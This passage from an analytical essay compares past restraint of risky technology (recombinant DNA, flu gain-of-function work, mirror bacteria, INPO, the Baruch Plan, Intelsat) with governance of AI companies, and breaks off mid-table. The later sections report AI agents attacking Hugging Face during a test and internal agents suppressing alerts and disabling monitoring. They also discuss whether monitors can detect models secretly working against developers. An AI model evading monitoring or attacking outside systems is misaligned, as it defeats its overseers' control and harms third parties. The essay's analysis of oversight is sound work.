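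Commercial interest in gene cloning soon grew. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and the first major company based on it, Genentech, opened in 1976. In 1977, as soon as a valuable result was within reach, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. The breach was minor, and they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

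Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA object mainly to who attended and what the organisers left off the agenda. The scientists who wanted to use the technique judged its safety, while laboratory staff and the public, who would share the risk, had almost no say. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that states dealt with biological weapons in a separate treaty, which took effect a month after the conference. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and asked a panel of residents to investigate. The panel allowed the work to continue with a few extra precautions, which is a small piece of evidence that lay people can judge a technical risk without simply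 refusing it.

No disaster followed, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The lack of accidents doesn't show whether he was right, because either effective containment or the absence of any danger could explain it. Experiments gave better evidence. When researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Nobody knew this in 1974, so the pause may have been sensible even though the danger turned out to be small.

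### Making viruses spread more easily

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. An escaped virus could have harmed people everywhere, but only the two groups, their institutions and the NIH, which paid for the work, took part in the decision to proceed.

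A US biosecurity board reviewed the experiments only when the papers were ready to publish. The viruses already existed by then, so its members could vote only on what to publish. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out key details. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

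Expert estimates of the risk in this dispute differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier, who did the experiments, replied that a pandemic would result less than once in 33 billion years. This fits the model in which the most optimistic actor goes ahead, although Fouchier also had a professional interest in continuing.

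In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH commissioned an outside company to analyse the risks and benefits. When the pause ended in December 2017, the health department began to review such proposals before funding them. The reviews did not cover private work, and only a few projects were examined in the first years.

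The American rules were still unsettled at the start of 2026. A broader federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also told them to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new abilities, until they had done so. They missed the deadline. Trump also asked for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money, which a funding pause does not affect.

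### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of life's molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA contains right-handed sugars, but a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

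A group of scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages and argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe. They thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The proposal leaves researchers free to make individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

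Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Some chemists and biologists think the warning exaggerates the danger, since a mirror bacterium might struggle to find food, and they worry that people will come to fear harmless research too. The warning is not binding. Restraint has also been easy so far, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no laboratory can make one yet, but it will be tested if someone gets close to making one.

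### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Teller, Berg and Adamala all worked in the fields they worried about. Many AI insiders have also raised concerns, and the heads of leading developers have called for slower progress. Insiders' warnings helped to start each of these debates, but the Manhattan Project shows that such warnings don't guarantee an independent check.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because tens of firms and countries are developing it. Far fewer can train the most capable models, perhaps no more than the number of laboratories that could have ignored Berg's letter. But those laboratories shared a funder, the NIH, which could set conditions for all of them and cut off their money. No single body has that power over AI companies, which raise money from competing investors and, increasingly, from their own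 customers.

Commercial pressure is the clearest difference. Biologists agreed to their pause two years before Genentech existed, whereas Anthropic made its latest promises while selling shares at a valuation of about a trillion dollars. The insulin episode suggests that even scientists who accept a rule will be tempted to cut corners when the reward is large.

Biologists could also say exactly which work they were giving up. A laboratory could stop inserting tumour-virus DNA and still do other research, and a chemist can make mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. A more capable AI model is both useful for medicine and dangerous for computer security, so it is hard to give up only the dangerous part. Developers can still postpone a training run, as Anthropic did in November 2026. A date is easy to check, but it does not specify what they must learn before they continue.

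It is also harder to know when to resume work in AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate heat losses from well-understood physics, and biologists could use mice to test whether the dangers they feared were real. Saunders doubts that such precise estimates are possible for AI. He ranks the available evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes", and tests that look for dangerous abilities but find none fall somewhere in the middle. These tests are weaker evidence than a measured reaction rate, because a model may behave differently once people use it.

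Finally, the biologists of 1974 competed for prizes and publications, but few of them thought it would be a catastrophe for a rival laboratory to clone a gene first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means their enmity was close to zero. By waiting, they risked losing little more than some credit. The physicists of 1942 thought a German bomb would be a catastrophe, and they kept working. Some AI leaders speak in much the same way about losing to China, and sometimes to one another.

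## Which shared institutions have restrained dangerous technologies?

A permanent institution has to last for decades, whereas the biologists' moratorium of 1974 had to hold for about seven months. Its survival depends largely on what members gain by belonging and lose by leaving, especially during long quiet periods when they begin to doubt its value. American electricity companies founded a body in 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants, and it still does. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, but the proposal failed. Countries readily joined Intelsat, a consortium that began in 1964 and ran a shared satellite network, but its purpose was not to prevent a catastrophe.

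### Why utilities began to police one another

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity escaped, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants. The rest of the industry lost far more, though it had nothing to do with the accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied nuclear power as a possible model for oil companies, blamed the reaction to the accident for keeping the industry from expanding for more than three decades, though costs were already rising and orders falling before 1979.

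The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. Officials said that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, Rees wrote, the utilities united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". A careless operator imposed an externality on every other operator as well as on its neighbours, and the other operators were rich and organised enough to respond.

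It also helped that the utilities barely competed with each other. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in exclusive territories at prices that state regulators approved, so a company could send its best engineers to help a struggling plant in another state without losing customers.

A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to whatever the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

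### Grades in a private room

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members, and its board consists mainly of their chief executives. Its influence begins with its knowledge of how each plant runs. As the Deepwater Horizon commission described the system around 2010, an inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and asked whether staff learned from earlier mistakes, which is hard to capture in a checklist. INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear plant sites every two years.

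The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 10 to 15% of sites, or seven to ten, received a 3 or a 4, few enough for everyone in the room to remember. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other executives might then offer to lend that plant staff.

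Poor INPO grades are embarrassing, and they also raise a plant's insurance costs. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site to pay for cleaning up after an accident. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the grades and charges better plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and by 2010 none had tried. The insurer's board would probably have discussed cancelling the utility's cover. Because the insurance is compulsory, membership is hard to give up even though the law doesn't require it.

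INPO can also afford to hire people whom operators respect. It matches industry salaries, and its 2010 budget of $99 million was just under $1 million per reactor. Even so, some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more authority.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

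The case that made INPO's reputation also shows how slowly peer pressure can work. In December 1984, its inspectors found declining standards at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors. They returned a year later and gave it a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. In October 1986, the inspectors found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

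The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Pate's own account gives INPO less credit. It appears in a January 1988 letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO had warned repeatedly about poor supervision and bad attitudes, but people working the shifts exposed the worst problems. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. They told management what they saw and, when that brought no change, went to the NRC.

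The commission also reports that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. The rule may have come later, but in 1986 INPO evidently could not or would not close a plant it considered among the worst in the country.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the regulator no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation. After the NRC's order, the company itself asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers. The panel objected that senior managers were blaming the operators for failures that began at headquarters. In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according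 to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million. At most half a percent of that was a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The rest went to repairs and replacement electricity. The NRC's main leverage was its power to keep the plant closed, and INPO's criticism had far more influence once the company needed permission to reopen.

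### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American plants improved greatly in INPO's first three decades. The commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, show that between 2007 and 2014 the median reactor could produce about 91% of its maximum output.

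It is much harder to say how much INPO contributed to this. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC changed its rules over the same years. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and frequent critic of the industry, credits both the companies and the regulator, and singles out an NRC rule on maintenance. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so avoiding ten a year would pay for INPO's whole 2010 budget. It also cites MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, but a model is not a substitute for a comparison with non-members.

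The absence of another meltdown also doesn't prove that reactors are safe. A hundred reactors running for 45 years add up to 4,500 reactor-years. If none melts down in that time, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the accident rate at about three per 4,500 reactor-years, with 95% confidence. A fleet of a hundred could therefore still average one meltdown every 15 years. Shutdown and exposure figures are better evidence because there are many more events to count, although they measure the danger of a meltdown only indirectly.

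Lochbaum argues that INPO has failed repeatedly. Its standards are higher than the NRC's, so any plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. He lists eight plants where this happened, seven of which had to close for more than a year. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid had eaten almost through the reactor lid before anyone noticed in 2002. The list shows that peer pressure sometimes fails. Estimating how often would also require knowing how many plants INPO warned and put right before the NRC had to act, and those records are confidential.

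### The price of secrecy

Confidentiality probably makes INPO's inspectors more useful to plant staff, who can admit a mistake to a visiting colleague more easily if it will not appear in a newspaper. INPO then shares the lessons with other plants without naming the site. But residents near a plant, who bear part of the risk, cannot see its grade.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that relying on INPO's warnings had reduced public disclosure. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case involved faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. Operators received INPO's warning, but unlike an NRC notice, it was not public. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. The campaign group Public Citizen compared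 56 confidential INPO reports with the NRC's public ones for the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas INPO examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

Effective private inspection can also be used to justify weaker public inspection. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own, although the NRC had cut one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) adds that the industry resisted government inspection of its management practices, and that the NRC left the subject to INPO in the mid-1980s. Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.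 Peach Bottom suggests that this reasoning is dangerous, because INPO needed a regulator that could close the plant, and Ellis's own slides call self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

The fear that keeps the industry cooperating may be fading too. By April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several others told Camacho that they might join, and an adviser to one of them thought it too early to commit. A start-up without a working reactor gains nothing yet from fewer shutdowns and has no fleet for a regulator to close. The established utilities could lose dozens of reactors if a newcomer has an accident, but they can't compel the newcomer to join.

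### An authority that would own the danger

The American plan of 1946 relied on ownership. In March, a group under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, reported to a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge each government's intentions. They would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, and few talented scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

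Lilienthal's group divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, own the plants that made bomb material and carry out research on explosives. Countries could keep small research reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine. A secret enrichment plant would then be a violation whatever its owner intended, so cheating would be easier to recognise. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants on their own territory. The line between safe and dangerous activities was less firm than the group hoped, because it relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, and scientists soon qualified the claim that this would work.

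President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Acheson thought this was a mistake, since a voting rule would not make a great power submit once it had decided to break the treaty, and punishing it would mean war in any case.

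Besides the loss of its veto, the Soviet Union objected that the new authority, most of whose members would be friendly to the United States, would own mines and factories on Soviet soil, and that inspectors would see military secrets. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and even after it gave them up, its scientists would know how to make more. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb first, destroying all existing bombs within three months, and setting up controls afterward. The Americans saw no way to verify such a ban.

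In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council still had to act on it, and the Soviet Union could veto it there. Talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Stalin had reason to refuse the Baruch Plan even without Baruch's additions, which made refusal easier and which some historians blame for the plan's failure. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and could expect it to succeed within a few years. Accepting the plan meant giving up a weapon he would soon have in return for a place in an organisation he could not control. The Americans would have had to trust a rival whose factories they could not see. Whichever side moved first would be exposed until the other followed, as an AI company would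 be if it paused without knowing whether its competitor had.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They observe that an international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of national programmes under inspection, as Lilienthal's group also argued. But a strong state has to worry that a rival will capture the monopoly or cheat. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals and required intrusive inspections mainly of countries without the bomb. Emery-Xu and his colleagues note that the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

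### Intelsat and the weighted vote

Intelsat's members shared a valuable satellite network, whose failures could interrupt calls and lose the owners money but not cause a catastrophe. Its history is useful more narrowly, as an example of how a dominant country persuaded others to join an organisation it controlled, and how those countries later reduced its control.

In 1964 only the United States could offer a commercial satellite service between continents. Under the interim agreement of that August, each member's telephone company or agency paid a share of the costs, received the same share of the revenue and had votes in proportion. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, held 61%. Western Europe had about 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan held the rest. An important decision needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 points from others, or 73.5 in all.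 Comsat could therefore block any important decision but could not pass one alone. The Europeans could also block one if they voted together, because the other members had only 69.5 points. New members would reduce these shares, but the agreement kept Comsat's from falling below 50.6%.

Comsat also managed the system, and American manufacturers won most of the contracts. Other countries joined anyway. They got a share of the profits, and telephone and television links across oceans without building rockets. They also knew the terms were temporary, because the agreement provided for a conference on permanent arrangements.

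That conference opened in 1969 and lasted more than two years. Under the resulting agreement, which came into force in 1973, each member's investment was based on its use of the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. The board could approve a major decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. A member with 40% could still block the first route but not the second, so the United States lost its absolute veto. A separate assembly gave every country one vote, and Intelsat's own staff gradually replaced Comsat as manager.

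American control of launches had also discouraged competitors. When France and Germany wanted an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite, the United States agreed only on condition that they not use the satellite commercially. This restriction strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network. Later, private satellites and undersea cables gave customers other choices, and in 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

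Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, which is sensible for a telephone network because the members who pay most have the most to lose. That rule would be harder to justify in an AI institution modeled on Intelsat, because AI might kill people who had invested nothing.

### Which conditions do AI companies share?

| Condition | INPO | Atomic authority of 1946 | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
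| Common exposure to harm | Strong: one accident could stop the whole industry | Strong in a war, but only one side had the bomb | Weak: mainly shared financial losses |
| Ability to inspect | Good: fixed plants and familiar designs | Poor: the Soviet Union would not open its territory | Hardly needed |
| Power to exclude | Insurance, with an NRC licence behind it | None that could restrain a great power | American launches, until Europe had a rocket |
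| Gains from membership | Fewer shutdowns and cheaper insurance | Peaceful nuclear technology, at the price of a weapon | Communications and a share of revenue |
| Government backing | A regulator able to close plants | Rival governments with no authority above them | A treaty and strong American support |

AI companies most resemble the nuclear utilities in being few and expert. A handful of frontier developers employ many of the people who could tell whether another developer's precautions were adequate. It is less certain that an accident at one developer would hurt the others. A catastrophe would hurt them all, but INPO was formed after an accident that killed nobody and still hurt every utility's business. Investors did not punish the AI industry in the same way after the break-ins of 2026, and Anthropic's share sale went ahead. A smaller accident at one developer might even send customers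 to its rivals, which could hardly happen to a utility with an exclusive territory.

Competition also makes peer inspection awkward. A visiting engineer from a rival laboratory would see methods worth billions of dollars. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected drilling companies to share this worry, and to need assurance that cooperating on safety would not break antitrust law. Inspectors on long-term contracts with no ties to a rival would reduce the problem, but they would miss much of what INPO's inspectors learn by returning to their own plants.

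There is also less agreement about what an AI inspector should look for. INPO's teams know what a well-run control room looks like, but nobody can yet say with similar confidence whether a new model will behave safely. Chips are easier to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, while advanced chips come from a supply chain with only a few critical suppliers. A government might therefore be able to count chips, and perhaps withhold them from a developer that refused inspection, just as the nuclear insurer could withhold its cover.

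American AI developers don't need a licence or a billion dollars of insurance to train a model, so they could leave an AI version of INPO if they disliked it. Voluntary supervision without such requirements behind it has a poor record. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found a related weakness in oil drilling, where the trade association that wrote the safety standards also lobbied against regulation. Industry officials complained that its standards had sunk to a level that almost every company could already meet. An AI standards body that also lobbied for the industry would face the same temptation to keep its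 standards low.

INPO also asks less of utilities than many people want to ask of AI companies. It judges how well a company runs a reactor that the NRC has already licensed, and good marks usually save the company money. It doesn't have to persuade a member to give up a more powerful reactor that a rival is about to build. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have had to ask for that kind of sacrifice, and it was never created.

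## What can restrain the leaders of a single AI company?

AI developers have no regulator like the one that can close nuclear plants, and Anthropic warned investors that damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Most of the power to overrule a chief executive therefore lies inside the company, with the people who elect its directors, the committees that review its models and the staff who build them.

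### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Directors hire and dismiss a chief executive, so control of a company depends largely on who chooses the directors.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove its leader against his will |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity | The directors, whom the foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | An independent trust chooses most; the seven founders dominate the vote for the rest | The directors, most of whom the trust can replace |
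| Google DeepMind | The shareholders of its owner, Alphabet; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes | Alphabet's management |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Nobody |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | Nobody |

Zuckerberg and Musk can vote out any director who opposes them. Demis Hassabis, by contrast, answers to Alphabet's executives, because DeepMind is a division of the company. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make them more independent, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's executives can therefore stop Hassabis if he is reckless, but they can also overrule him if he is more cautious than they are.

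Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders have a special share that gives them a majority on ordinary shareholder matters, and that each founder has one vote on how to use it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, therefore need two of the other five to win a vote. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct the majority. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, the special share lapses after a further 450 days.

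Neither the trustees nor the founders, voting as shareholders, decide whether to train or release a model. Trustees who thought Amodei reckless would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule him. That might work over several months, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only about two and a half days. Management also has a say in who joins the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee.

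### Founders or committees?

Founder control protects a leader both from investors who want faster releases and from investors with good reason to complain. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at shareholder meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder can also use this control to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic told investors that its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

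Sharing control among seven people should prevent some reckless decisions. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, one person approves a moderately harmful step 15.9% of the time, while a majority of seven independent people would approve it only 1.5% of the time. But Anthropic's founders are not very independent, because they left OpenAI together, work from much the same evidence, and each hold more than 240 million shares and options. They would probably approve such a step more than 1.5% of the time.

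A committee can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. At OpenAI, three bodies share decisions about safeguards. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two OpenAI organisations as named defendants and no individual executive.

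A company could reduce this problem by making one named executive responsible for any decision to proceed and giving a committee only the power to veto it. In the same model, if their errors were independent, the executive and a majority of a five-member committee would both approve the harmful step in about 0.5% of cases, but would still approve an equally beneficial step in 81.5%. The committee must be able to enforce its veto, however, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that they could not enforce their decision even though they had the legal authority to make it.

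### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and its board had six members. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave almost no details. Greg Brockman, whom they removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

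OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of its technology, so employees could have continued their work there, under a board with no charitable mission. Altman returned on 21 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

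The crisis provides only limited evidence about safety vetoes. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. An outside law firm concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust. Staff might react differently if directors delayed one model by three months and showed them the evidence, though they would still have a reason to object if the delay reduced the value of their shares.

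Altman rejoined the board that month, and in December OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the business. Ten former employees, supported by three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*). The two officials could intervene because OpenAI was a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, and they told its board in a letter that the plan was subject to their review (Mondaq, *Too Much Chatter?*). OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control.

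The officials let a revised plan proceed in October 2025, subject to conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares but kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. But when the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to supervise.

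### How a dangerous model could get through

Suppose early tests suggest that a model in training could break into outside computers. The first restraint should be the company's written thresholds, which specify which abilities require stronger safeguards or a halt. But the company wrote the thresholds and can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI added its exception for rivals' releases in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its stricter security standard, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since early thresholds were partly guesswork. A company could still revise its thresholds without weakening the rule for the model at hand, for example by requiring a board committee's consent and a six-month wait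 before any relaxation takes effect.

If the model crosses a threshold, the company may write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not reward the models for working against their developers;
- demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour;
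- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors can miss the behaviour. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The same month, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system.

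Staff may notice a flaw in the safety case, but they can lose their jobs for objecting. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR.

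Another possible restraint is the board's veto over releases. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported OpenAI's 2024 announcement that its safety committee could delay releases, and the 2025 conditions confirmed this power. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so there was not yet a release to delay. Directors can also act only on what they know, and Toner later said that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both may be good judges of risk, but neither made a career in AI research, so they need someone to interpret the tests for them.

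Five checks, the last of them an outside audit, offer less protection if they rely on the same evidence. If each missed a dangerous model half the time and their failures were independent, only about 3% of such models would get past all five. But the thresholds, the safety case and the board's decision may all rely on the same tests, so one misleading result could defeat all three. An outside evaluator adds most when it can gather its own evidence.

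### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and other developers have made similar arrangements. These tests show how a model behaves but reveal little about how the company trained it or whether managers ignored a warning. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can investigate both. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same.

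Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish, while those in the lowest carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

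OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table compares two of them with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of a risk assessor on the staff | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve |
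| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and documents | No results about models used only internally |

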